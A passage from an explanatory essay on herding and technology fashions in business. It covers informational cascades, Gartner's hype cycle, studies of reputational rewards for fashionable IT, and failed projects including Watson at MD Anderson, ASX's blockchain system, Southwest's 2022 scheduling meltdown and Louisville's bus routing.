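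Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd without sharing blame, even when smart managers' errors are unrelated. Scharfstein and Stein needed shared errors only because they chose a special case, in which two conflicting pieces of evidence leave both choices equally likely to be right. If most people already lean towards buying, the first manager's purchase makes buying seem even more likely to be right. A second manager who wants to look clever then buys too, even if her own evidence is unfavourable, because buying still seems the better bet.

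The model also assumes that employers learn how good an investment was even if a manager turned it down. With software, they often don't find out. If the repair firm rejects a chatbot, it may never learn what the chatbot would have done. A manager then gets little credit for refusing a bad tool, and may have to keep explaining the refusal if the tool is popular. This probably makes refusal less attractive than it is in the model.

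### Learning from other people's choices

Managers with no worries about reputation or legitimacy may still copy other firms, because those firms might know something they don't. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can lead to an informational cascade, which begins when it is best for someone to follow earlier decisions whatever their own information.

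Suppose a chatbot is worth buying, but no firm knows this. Each firm privately runs a test that gives the right answer 60% of the time. The firms then decide in turn whether to buy, and each sees what earlier firms decided but not what their tests found.

1. The first firm follows its own test.
2. The second firm can work out the first firm's result from its decision. If its own test agrees, it does the same. If the tests conflict, they cancel out, and it tosses a coin.
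3. If both firms rejected the chatbot, the third concludes that the first had a bad result and that the second probably did too. One good result of its own cannot outweigh this, so it rejects the chatbot regardless.
4. The third firm's decision therefore reveals nothing about its test. The fourth firm is in exactly the same position, and so is every firm after it.

The chance that the first two firms both buy is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48. The chance that both reject is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the third firm starts afresh. Sooner or later a cascade begins, and the chance that it is the wrong one is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. The general formula in the paper, for a long line of firms whose tests are right with probability p, gives the same figure:

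chance of a wrong cascade = (p − 2)(p − 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

The example is symmetrical, so if the chatbot were useless, there would be a 37% chance that almost everyone bought it.

Copying is reasonable for each firm. A firm that ignored the others and trusted its own test would be wrong 40% of the time, and copying improves on that a little. But the firms as a group waste information, because nobody can learn from the later firms' tests in a cascade. If 101 firms pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would choose correctly about 98% of the time.

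A prestigious first buyer can make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first firm's information is slightly better than everyone else's, the second firm follows it, and so does every later firm. Thousands of purchases may then rest on one firm's test. The third and later firms would be better off if the first firm were slightly less well informed, because the second would then use its own test as well.

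Because cascades rest on so little evidence, a small amount of new public information can end them. The researchers offer a possible example from a New Mexico village, where growers adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, when the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This collapse is consistent with a cascade, but also with ordinary trial and error, since the growers may have judged the yield correctly and only later discovered that taste mattered to them too.

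The theory applies best when the price does not respond to each purchase. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that in a simple stock market, early buyers push up the price until a later investor with bad news no longer wants to follow them. A software licence usually costs much the same after a rival has bought one, so the price does little to discourage firms from copying each other.

### Telling the explanations apart

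These mechanisms can produce the same sales figures. Ottaviani and Sørensen found a special case in which herding for reputation and herding for information lead to the same decisions. Firms may also make the same choice without copying one another, because they have similar problems and respond to the same news. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". If fifty repair firms buy route-planning software after fuel prices double, each may have calculated for itself that the software was worth buying.

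A count of adopters over time is therefore not enough to tell these models apart. The most useful evidence would be a record of what managers believed before and after they learned of other firms' choices, such as a dated evaluation or the minutes of a meeting. A manager who writes "our trial was poor, but the others must know something" is in a cascade, while one who reports the same poor trial but adds "we can't be the only firm without it" is worried about legitimacy or competition. Few managers write down their reasons, and those who copy to protect their careers have a strong reason not to.

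Researchers can look for changes that should affect one motive and not another. If an independent laboratory publishes disappointing test results, a cascade should break quickly, however many firms have joined it. Copying for legitimacy should last longer, because the pressure to conform grows with the number of adopters. If firms can use a tool without outsiders knowing, they gain no legitimacy by adopting it, though they can still learn from rivals they happen to observe. If career worries drive the copying, hired managers should imitate more than owners who risk their own money. That comparison needs care, since owners and hired managers tend to run different kinds of firm.

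### When copying is sensible

Copying is a reasonable way to avoid evaluating a tool when earlier adopters had a similar problem and judged the tool for themselves. The choices of ten dispatchers are good evidence for an eleventh if each tested a solver on their own rosters, but they add little to a famous firm's choice if all ten bought the solver because that firm did. Eyster and Rabin, in *Rational and Naive Herding*, study people who treat every earlier choice as an independent judgement. Such people can become fully confident in a wrong choice, and on average they can even do worse than if they had seen nobody else's decision.

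Sometimes a tool becomes more useful as others adopt it. If all the repair firm's suppliers use one ordering system, the firm has good reason to use it too, even if another system is better designed. The firm may also reasonably buy a tool to keep an important customer, as long as it treats the price as a cost of keeping that customer and does not expect better rosters.

For the roster itself, the firm has little need to copy. It can run last month's jobs through the new software and compare the driving time with what the dispatcher achieved. This trial should be far more reliable than the 60% tests in the example. But one firm pays for the trial and others can learn from it for free, so each has a reason to wait. Bikhchandani and Sharma illustrate the harm with a line of a hundred investors. If the second to the tenth all acted on their own information instead of following the first, the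 remaining ninety would be much more likely to choose correctly.

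## The hype cycle and the rewards of following fashion since 1995

A firm that hopes to learn from other firms' trials has to decide how long to wait. Since 1995 managers have had a well-known chart to help them. That year Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, described the phases of what became the hype cycle, according to t2informatik's *What is the Hype Cycle?* The chart shows expectations for a new technology rising to a peak, falling and partly recovering. Gartner divides it into five phases:

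1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: more firms use the product, but there is still more hype than proof that it works.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: early adopters see some benefits, and others begin to understand how to adapt the technology to their own needs.
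5. Plateau of Productivity: more users see real benefits, and the technology becomes mainstream.

### A curve drawn in advance

Gartner's analysts decide where a technology belongs on the hype cycle using research, surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients. In 2010 they rated 1,800 technologies in 75 reports. Gartner (2010) explained that each phase has its own signs in the market, investment and adoption.

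The vertical axis of the hype cycle represents expectations but has no units. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, identify two separate theories behind the curve. One is a burst of hype, which a researcher might measure by counting hopeful news stories. The other is the S-curve, in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. News stories and technical performance have no common unit, so nobody can add them to get the curve's height.

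The curve also has the same shape for every technology. An analyst chooses how far along it to place a technology, and that choice determines the technology's height. A technology on the Slope of Enlightenment therefore appears to have gone through a peak and a trough, even if it had neither.

Sometimes a technology moves backwards on the curve, although the horizontal axis represents time. In 2023 Gartner placed cloud AI services, which firms rent over the internet, on the Slope of Enlightenment. A year later they had fallen to the bottom of the curve, as THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported. Gartner attributed the fall to the arrival of many new services based on generative AI, and to problems that suppliers and users had with capacity, reliability and changing costs. Those were sensible reasons to lower the rating, but the label now covered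 different products, so a manager could not have used the 2023 position to predict what would happen next.

### How many technologies follow the curve

Steinert and Leifer also compared the chart with data. They reviewed Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies, and tested three more closely: tidal power, solar panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each of the three, they counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure public interest. After this comparison, they strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended an explicit mathematical model that would let the analysts calculate a technology's position.

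Three energy technologies are a small sample, and a power plant takes much longer to build than software takes to install. But Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, later looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies there too. They still thought the idea of hype was useful. Expectations for a technology can peak, collapse and recover, and researchers could study this within older models of how technologies develop, without having to adopt Gartner's curve.

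The clearest estimate of how many technologies complete the hype cycle comes from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended an earlier study by the investor Michael Mullany, using Gartner's data and further calculations. Perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others become widely used without going through this cycle. Of those that fall into the trough, an estimated six in ten never recover. These figures are rough, because they depend partly on Gartner's own judgements about where each technology belonged in the cycle, but they are still a good reason not to treat a trough as a sign that a recovery is coming.

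Gartner does not seem to have answered these critics directly, and it still describes the hype cycle as an "objective map" that helps firms avoid adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late or hanging on too long. These are all mistakes of timing, but the repair firm from the earlier example first has to work out whether a technology suits its roster at all, which it cannot learn from the technology's position on the curve.

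### Generative AI in the trough, agents at the peak

Generative AI moved quickly through the early phases, from the top of the curve in 2023 to near the trough by mid-2024. BigDATAwire (2025) reported in August that Gartner had placed it in the trough. Buyers were partly responsible, since only 43% of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI. By October 2026, according to Gartner (2026), concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth their cost.

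AI agents are at an earlier stage. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts them at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. In a Gartner survey of technology executives, 17% of organisations had deployed agents, but more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the most aggressive plans for any emerging technology in the survey. Gartner expects firms to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls.

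A figure like 60% could contribute to a bandwagon effect. A manager who reads that most organisations plan to deploy agents may feel pressure to follow firms that haven't deployed any yet.

### Admired and better paid

Adopting a technique near its peak may be risky for a company but can still benefit its image and its chief executive. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, looked for such rewards at the 100 largest American industrial companies for which they had data on reputation or executive pay, including DEC, the owner of XCON. They studied three management fashions of the early 1990s: quality programmes, self-managing teams, and "empowerment" (giving employees more say in decisions).

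A company can talk about a technique without using it, so Staw and Epstein measured the connection in three ways:

- Exposure was the number of press articles that mentioned both the company and one of the techniques, relative to the company's size.
- Focus was the share of the company's total press coverage that those articles made up. Staw and Epstein thought publicity departments would find this harder to inflate, because it means giving up coverage of other subjects.
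- Implementation recorded whether the company really had a quality programme. George Easton, a former senior examiner for a national quality award, had already interviewed managers at 176 firms, and he and a colleague had rejected 53 whose efforts seemed inadequate. Of Staw and Epstein's 100 companies, 36 were on the resulting list.

Staw and Epstein measured financial performance by combining returns on sales, assets and equity. Companies with a high focus on the techniques in 1994 did slightly worse the following year. Over three to five years, they found no relationship between press coverage and changes in performance, and quality programmes made no clear difference either.

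Quality programmes did, however, go with better reputations in Fortune magazine's annual survey, which asks executives, outside directors and financial analysts to rate large companies. In 1995, companies with a programme scored about 0.35 points higher than others with the same size, performance and 1991 reputation. This gap is noticeable because the average score was 6.7 and most companies were within a point of it. Press exposure also predicted a better reputation, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for whether a company had a programme. The results for focus were weaker, and one of them is significant only by the lenient statistical test that the researchers chose.

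Financial analysts were about as impressed as executives were. The raters gave these companies higher marks for innovation and quality of management, which are hard to check, but not for financial soundness or use of assets.

Chief executives also benefited. In 1995 their salaries and bonuses averaged $2.2 million, and this pay rose more at companies associated with the techniques. Company performance had little effect on it. Staw and Epstein found no link between the techniques and long-term pay, such as stock options. They suggested this was because boards usually tie long-term pay to results.

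The study does not prove that quality programmes were useless. Its sample was small, and its results are compatible with any effect on financial performance from a modest loss to a gain large enough to lift an average company above about 70% of the others. Staw and Epstein also acknowledged that company-wide returns are a crude measure, and that they might have found benefits by looking at individual plants or defect counts. If many rivals improve quality at the same time, customers may gain a great deal without any one company outperforming the rest.

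### What makes a technology fashionable

Information technology has similar fashions, and a tool's popularity can depend more on the problems its sellers say it solves than on its original purpose. Wang (2009), in *Popular Concepts beyond Organizations*, studied press coverage of enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that connects a company's accounts, orders, stock and other records. ERP became more popular when the press paid more attention to certain business problems that its promoters claimed it would solve, but attention to the problem it was first designed to solve made no difference. This fits the garbage can model's idea of solutions in search of problems.

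The promoters could not reliably predict which ideas would succeed. Thomas Davenport, who helped to introduce business process re-engineering, said that people like him "throw this stuff against the wall" and that some of it sticks. University researchers may do little to restrain these fashions. *Fashion waves in information systems research and practice* (2009) reports that academic interest in information systems also comes in short bursts and closely parallels practitioners' interests.

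Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, then asked what happened to the companies that followed these trends. The study covered 109 large American companies from 1994 to 2003. All of them had appeared in Fortune's reputation lists and had reported their technology budgets in an annual survey. It followed eight innovations, each of which had a period of fashion:

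- ERP
- customer relationship management
- data warehouses, which collect a company's records for analysis
- e-commerce
- groupware, for sharing work between colleagues
- knowledge management
- application service providers, which rent out software over a network
- business process re-engineering

Like Staw and Epstein, Wang separated talk from action. One measure was how often the press mentioned a company in the same article as a technology that was gaining popularity. The other was how much money the company invested in such technologies. Both went with higher reputation and higher chief executive pay the following year:

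| Increase | Reputation the next year | Chief executive's salary and bonus the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more mentions | up 0.52% | up about 0.27% |
| $1 million more invested | up 0.66 points on a scale of 1 to 10 | up about $45,000 |

The direction of these estimates is more believable than their size. A large company can easily spend $10 million on an ERP system. If every million added 0.66 points to its reputation, the system would add 6.6 points, enough to turn one of the least admired companies in America into one of the most admired. The estimate for mentions has the same problem. If a 1% rise in mentions always went with a 0.52% rise in reputation, doubling the mentions would multiply a company's score by about 1.43, taking an average company from 6.7 points to 9.6. Yet a company can double its mentions by going from two articles to four, which few people would notice. The estimates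 may describe small differences between similar companies, but they are too unreliable for calculating the return on a technology budget.

The financial results differed from those for quality programmes. Mentions alone made no difference to later performance, which Wang measured with the same three returns. Companies that invested more than their peers performed worse the following year but better by the third year.

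### Did managers want the approval?

These findings make it more plausible that managers follow fashions to win approval, but they do not show what any manager was thinking. Staw and Epstein wrote that the gains in legitimacy and pay might be deliberate goals or just lucky consequences. They thought researchers would have to survey executives about their motives or watch them make decisions.

The rewards might also come from having an energetic chief executive, who may start new programmes, charm journalists and negotiate a large salary without any one of these leading to the others. Staw and Epstein controlled for a company's size and past performance but did not measure its leader's energy.

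Chief executives' pay may also rise with technology in general. *CEO Compensation and Information Technology* examined more than 2,500 firms in 53 industries between 1992 and 2006. Chief executives earned more in industries where information technology made up a larger share of capital, and their pay rose as that share grew. Some of the apparent reward for fashionable technology could therefore reflect this wider pattern.

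Fashion does seem to affect reputation, at least. Wang found that companies gained no reputation from technologies that had passed their peak of popularity in the press. If people simply admired modern equipment, they should have admired a data warehouse just as much after press coverage of it declined.

Wang also found that press mentions were associated with a better reputation even when the company had not invested in the technology, so the company could not have earned that reputation by using the technology well. This resembles AI washing, where a firm exaggerates its use of AI, though the companies in the study may not have claimed anything. Counting mentions is an imprecise measure, because an article may name a company that sells a technology or has had trouble with one.

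Even if no manager plans for these rewards, they may affect which tools companies buy. In Wang's study, the chief executive's pay rose in the year after the investment, while the company's performance was still suffering. A board that rewards an investment this early cannot know whether the tool works, so it may reward a bad choice as generously as a good one. Investments made after the peak brought no reward, which may also make companies less likely to buy older tools such as solvers.

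### The gains in the third year

Companies that invested in fashionable technology had overtaken their peers by the third year, probably in part because the technology itself helped. Their better reputation is unlikely to explain this, because companies that the press merely mentioned also gained reputation but performed no better. The improvement may have taken time because staff needed a year or two to learn a new system and reorganise their work around it. Economists call this kind of dip and recovery in performance a productivity J-curve.

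Wang reports that most of the eight technologies became part of the ordinary working systems of the companies that adopted them, which also suggests that they had value. Quality programmes, like quality circles before them, often did not last. Software may be harder to abandon because a company's records and daily routines come to depend on it. This dependence can keep a poor system in place as well as a good one, so continued use is weaker evidence of value than the improvement in returns.

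Wang concluded that following a technology fashion can be sensible if the approval it brings outweighs the short-term cost and the company's leaders understand the trade-off. This advice suits large companies like the 109 in the study, because a company that can absorb a bad year is more likely to survive to the third. The small repair firm may not be able to wait that long. The study also probably missed businesses that ran out of money halfway through an ERP project, since they would have dropped out of Fortune's lists and so out of the data.

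The results are also averages over eight very different technologies, so they could combine large gains at companies where a tool fitted with losses where it did not. Wang compared companies that invested heavily in fashionable technology with peers that invested less, not with companies that spent the same money on something unfashionable. Suppose the repair firm buys a popular booking system for $50,000 and is $10,000 better off by the third year. If spending the same money on a plain route planner would have left it $30,000 better off, following the fashion cost it $20,000.

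## Watson, blockchain and neglected scheduling systems, 2011 to 2023

Averages like Wang's cannot show whether an investment failed because a company chose the wrong tool or because it handled the right one badly. Auditors, consultants and regulators examined four expensive failures between 2011 and 2023 closely enough to separate these explanations, at least partly. Only two of the four involved anything sold as AI.

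### Watson at MD Anderson

IBM's question-answering system, Watson, beat two champions of the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. Lynda Chin, a researcher at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, thought Watson's technology could improve cancer treatment and took the idea to IBM, according to audit extracts in The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. Chin's husband, Ronald DePinho, was then president of MD Anderson, which belongs to the University of Texas.

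MD Anderson's specialists already knew how to treat these cancers, but doctors elsewhere were slow to learn of new treatments. A paper in the University of Texas System's *Meeting of the U. T. System Board of Regents* (2014) describes the proposed solution, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would draw on patient records and medical literature to suggest treatments and clinical trials. It would help physicians, including those in community practices, treat most cancers.

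Dinsmore argues in *More Trainwreck Thoughts* that MD Anderson started with Watson and then looked for a use for it, much like the computer in the garbage can model. That is a commentator's opinion, and the aim of spreading expertise was worthwhile. But MD Anderson did little to compare suppliers, awarding six of the project's seven service agreements without competition.

The first contract, in June 2012, was for a $2.4 million pilot covering lower-risk patients with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease that can turn into leukaemia. According to the trade magazine CIO, the project added five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. MD Anderson extended the IBM contract 12 times.

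MD Anderson publicised its Watson project well before it had results. In October 2013, when it had a prototype to show, it announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). Four months later its managers told the university's governing board that early tests were positive, and asked for up to $15 million of donated money to prepare the tool for community doctors. In their paper to the board, they acknowledged that they had not yet established whether those doctors would use it in their everyday work.

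By September 2016, MD Anderson had tested its IBM Watson system only internally, and no doctor was using it to treat patients. IBM had ended its support, and its agreement with the university stated that the system "is not ready for human investigational or clinical use". The project had cost $62.1 million, according to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* in Becker's Hospital Review. About $39 million of this went to IBM, and most of the rest to the consultancy PwC. MD Anderson put the project on hold and looked for new partners.

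The university's auditors found plenty of poor management. They sampled ten invoices and found evidence of proper review and approval for only two. Chin had told them that the project did not fall under the university's rules for IT projects, partly because donors were paying for it, but they disagreed. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she called the project an experiment and a technical success, and said that IBM and PwC had delivered what they owed, though not exactly as the original contracts described it. The university's chancellor accepted that research goals shift, but said the records were too incomplete to tell whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

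MD Anderson ran its internal pilots of the Advisor on its old medical records system. It switched to a new system in 2016, and nobody updated the Advisor to work with it.

The auditors examined contracts and purchasing and expressly gave no opinion on the system's abilities, so the audit does not settle whether Watson fitted the job. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes IBM's reply that Watson had achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support. That figure means little without a baseline, such as how often community doctors already chose the right treatment using published guidelines and a phone call to a specialist. The article also quotes an MD Anderson leukaemia doctor who found Watson "amazing" at putting together a patient's history, and better at it than he was, so a tool that only summarised records might have been useful.

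Better management might not have removed some of the obstacles Chin later named. Dinsmore reports that Chin cited messy medical records and a shortage of data from other hospitals. She also told the auditors that outside partners had shown little interest.

The price was another obstacle. According to Dinsmore, the contract set a minimum fee of $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year, once the system was fully operational. He estimates that MD Anderson saw about 300 patients a year with myelodysplastic syndrome. If the tool had served only them, it would have cost at least $18,000 per patient. This helps explain why the project had to expand, though MD Anderson had not yet shown that the tool improved anyone's treatment.

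IBM also sold Watson for Oncology, which it had trained with a New York cancer hospital. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of it in five countries. Its recommendations matched those of the hospitals' own specialist teams in from 23% to 96% of cases. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients and advanced disease. Even high agreement is of little use to a hospital that already has a good team, though it would be valuable in a town with no specialists.

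### A blockchain for the Australian stock exchange

The Australian stock exchange, ASX, chose a fashionable technology to replace CHESS, a system that worked. Since 1994 CHESS had recorded who owned Australian shares and exchanged shares for money after each trade. It was reliable but ageing, and in 2015 ASX announced plans to replace it. According to the accountancy firm EY, ASX decided in December 2017 to use distributed ledger technology, better known as blockchain, in which several organisations hold synchronised copies of a database.

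ASX hoped that brokers, banks and share registries would all work from one live record instead of keeping separate records and reconciling them, which would cut costs and allow new services. It chose Digital Asset, a young American company in which it owned a stake, to build the system.

There was reason to doubt the fit from the start, because a distributed ledger is most useful when organisations need a common record but don't trust any one of them to keep it. In Australia, everyone already relied on ASX to keep the record of share ownership. A conventional central database could also have sent brokers live data, without having to keep many copies in agreement.

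The new system also had to meet demanding requirements. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* states that it should meet the availability, resilience, recovery, performance and security requirements that CHESS already met. CHESS settles most trades in a single daily batch. It first sets each broker's purchases against its sales, so that a broker who bought 1,000 shares in a company and sold 900 receives only 100. Then it moves the shares and the money together. The calculation links many accounts, so the system has to update all of them correctly and on time.

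ASX postponed the launch several times and eventually asked the consultancy Accenture to review the software. The result, Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022), made 45 recommendations. As PostTrade 360° reported, it traced the design's difficulties to four causes:

- latency, or delays in processing
- concurrency, or handling many operations at the same time
- batch processing
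- technical constraints

These are problems of fit, because they concern the central task that CHESS already did every day. Finextra reports that Accenture also found problems with how ASX managed its supplier. ASX's chairman apologised and spoke of "significant technology, governance and delivery challenges". iTnews' *ASX axes blockchain-based core replacement* reports that ASX concluded from the review and its own experience that this blockchain system would not meet its needs. A different ledger design might have performed better, so the failure does not rule out using a blockchain to settle share trades.

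In November 2022 ASX halted the project and wrote off between A$245 million and A$255 million before tax (ASX, 2022). The write-off covered only the software spending that ASX had recorded as an asset. Trading firms had spent an estimated A$100 million or so more on preparing their own systems (Finextra). *ASIC and RBA urge ASX to address ‘serious deficiencies’* (Bragg, 2022) reported that the regulators told ASX to improve its ability to deliver the project and get it back on track.

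A year later ASX chose a conventional product from Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company. In August 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the markets regulator, sued ASX. ASIC alleged that ASX had misled the market in February 2022 by announcing that the blockchain project was progressing well and on track to go live in April 2023. Brokers had been planning their own work around ASX's dates. For outsiders, such announcements were weak evidence that blockchain suited share settlement.

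### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest Airlines had the right kind of software for scheduling its crews. It could help rebuild the schedule after cancellations on ordinary days, but it could not keep up in a crisis. Airlines were early and enthusiastic users of operations research, and crew scheduling is one of the field's standard problems. Every flight needs pilots and cabin crew who are in the right city, qualified for the aircraft and within the legal limits on working hours. When a flight is cancelled, its crew may be in the wrong place for their next flight, so the airline has to rebuild part of the schedule quickly.

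Shortly before Christmas 2022, a severe winter storm hit the United States. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest cancelled almost 17,000 flights and stranded about two million passengers. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told employees that the technology could not handle matching crews to aircraft. Schedulers had to do it by hand, and new disruptions kept undoing their work. Pilots and flight attendants waited on the phone for hours to tell the company where they were.

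Part of the difficulty was that a solver needs people's current locations to build a legal schedule, and Southwest's information went out of date faster than staff could correct it. The software was also better at rearranging flights in the next few hours than at sorting out a large backlog of past cancellations, so it suited ordinary disruptions but not one on this scale.

The president of Southwest's pilots' union told a Senate committee in February 2023 that pilots had complained about the scheduling technology for years. Watterson told the same committee that the airline had also been short of winter equipment, such as de-icing trucks. That shortage caused many of the early cancellations, so better software would have made the crisis smaller but not prevented it.

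None of this shows that Southwest neglected crew scheduling in order to spend money on AI. Companies have many reasons to put off improving a system that works on most days, and Southwest's case is evidence only of the harm that delay can cause.

The U.S. Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest Airlines for its 2022 holiday meltdown, 30 times larger than any penalty it had imposed before (U.S. Department of Transportation, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown*, 2023). Southwest also paid more than $600 million back to passengers. Only $35 million of the $140 million was a fine (Koenig, *Southwest Airlines agrees to $140m settlement for flight canceling meltdown*, 2023). Most of the rest was for compensating passengers, including in future delays.

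Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* reports that the department penalised Southwest for poor customer service, for failing to notify more than a million passengers properly and for slow refunds to thousands of others. The penalty was not a judgement on the airline's software. As part of the settlement, the department closed a separate investigation into whether Southwest had scheduled too many flights.

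Southwest kept its scheduling software rather than replacing it with something new and fashionable. The supplier updated the program to handle large numbers of past cancellations, and the airline bought more winter equipment.

### Louisville's school buses in 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, used an established method and still ended up with an unworkable bus plan. The district had too few drivers, and in June 2021 it hired the routing company AlphaRoute to optimise its bus routes and school opening times. AlphaRoute promoted its software as AI, but the work was operations research, using methods from MIT researchers who had redrawn Boston's school bus routes in 2017.

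The district already had staff who planned its bus routes, and by August 2021 it had removed about 200 routes in six or seven years. The next idea for reducing the number of drivers needed was to have three groups of school start times instead of two, so that each bus could make more runs in a morning. A study in 2010–11 had already recommended this, according to Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an independent audit that the district commissioned.

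A district can reduce the number of buses and drivers it needs by having each bus make more runs. For 1,200 morning runs, it needs 600 buses and drivers if each bus makes two runs, but only 400 if each makes three. However, delays carry over from one run to the next. If every run takes 15 minutes longer than planned and the timetable has no slack, a bus reaches its first school 15 minutes late, its second 30 and its third 45. A plan with fewer buses also leaves fewer to send when something goes wrong. A solver can account for these risks only if someone enters how long the runs really take and how much lateness the schools can accept.

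AlphaRoute's plan cut the number of routes from about 730 to 600. On the first day of school, 9 August 2023, many buses ran hours late, and the last children got home just before 10 p.m. The district closed its schools for more than a week.

The auditors found that the district lacked the technology for such a large change and that some of AlphaRoute's work was "sub-optimal", according to WHAS11's *Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco*. WDRB, a local television station, reported that the district had relied on "gut feelings" to estimate how many pupils would take the bus. The estimate matters because many pupils who are entitled to a seat never use it. If a planner expects 40 children on a bus and 60 turn up, the planned loading time will be wrong and the bus may run out of seats, however good the algorithm is.

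The district also changed too much at once. It introduced new start times on the same day as the new routes, along with a new system for choosing schools, which altered where thousands of children needed to go. A state audit in 2020 had recommended including the transport department in discussions about school choice. One person told Prismatic Services that everyone on the school side "knew it would be a heavy lift for transportation".

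An earlier plan would have limited the damage. In March 2022 officials proposed beginning with later start times at a few schools that August, but within weeks they decided instead to introduce everything across the district in August 2023. Beginning with a few schools would have given the planners real loading times and passenger numbers, though it could not have shown how the whole network would behave.

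AlphaRoute disputed much of the audit. The audit found that the company had overlooked nearly all the pupils at two schools, but its chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He also alleged that the auditor had a conflict of interest. The auditor declined to comment on his objections. The district's managers agreed with nearly all of the recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024). The auditors had to rely heavily on people's memories because few staff had kept notes of meetings or of the reasons for decisions.

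The software contract cost between $199,000 and a little over $265,000, according to the news site TheBlaze, a small sum compared with a week of lost schooling for a district of more than 90,000 pupils. Better routes could use drivers' time more efficiently, but they could not make up for such a large shortage of drivers. For the 2024–25 school year, the school board ended bus service for most pupils at magnet schools, which offer specialised programmes and draw children from a wide area.

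### Poor fit or poor execution

One way to separate the two is to ask whether a well-run project with the same tool would have succeeded:

| Case | Would better management have been enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| MD Anderson | Unclear | Nobody tested whether outside doctors treated patients better with the tool |
| ASX | Probably not | The design struggled with the core work of settlement |
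| Southwest | Partly | The software suited ordinary days but not a mass cancellation |
| Louisville | Probably, with a less ambitious plan | The method suited the problem, but the inputs and timetable were poor |

MD Anderson spent $62 million on Watson without collecting the evidence that would have shown whether it suited the problem, because managers expanded the project from one disease to seven before trying it at even one outside hospital. Bad execution can hide a bad fit or make a good tool look useless, so a manager who hears only that "the AI project failed" learns little about whether to buy a similar tool.

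The buyers' motives are harder to establish. Watson was famous and blockchain was fashionable, which is consistent with reputational herding, or copying others to share the blame. But the buyers also gave practical reasons, and none of these investigations was designed to find out what they privately believed. Fashion is hardly needed to explain Louisville's choice, since the district didn't have enough drivers and had an obvious reason to want shorter routes.

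Who suffered when the new tool failed also depended more on the old system than on the new one. ASX never switched CHESS off, so although the failure of its replacement was expensive, Australians could still buy and sell shares, and ASX could truthfully describe the existing system as "secure and stable". MD Anderson's doctors continued to treat patients without the Advisor. Louisville had replaced its old routes, start times and school choices at once, so it had no working plan to return to the next morning, and Southwest could fall back only on the telephone.

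## AI methods tested against older algorithms, 2018 to 2026

A firm can distinguish poor fit from poor execution by comparing a new tool with an older method on the same problem. Since 2018, researchers have run such tests on forecasting models, neural networks and large language models. The older methods often performed better, but the results depend heavily on how people use the AI, and newer models have already changed some of them.

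### Forecasting competitions

The best-known tests in forecasting are the M competitions, named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. Contestants receive the past values of thousands of data series, such as monthly sales, and predict the next values. The organisers then compare the predictions with what happened.

Simple methods did well in the first three competitions, according to INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*. A typical simple method is exponential smoothing, which corrects the last forecast by a fraction of its error:

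next forecast = previous forecast + α × (actual value − previous forecast)

If the repair firm expected 20 calls on Monday and got 30, and α is 0.2, it forecasts 22 calls for Tuesday, a calculation a spreadsheet can do.

The fourth competition, M4, took place in 2018 and used 100,000 time series from six fields, recorded at intervals from hourly to yearly. Pure machine-learning methods did worse than standard statistical methods, and combinations of methods did better than either. The winning entry combined exponential smoothing, a statistical method, with a neural network (Smyl, 2020).

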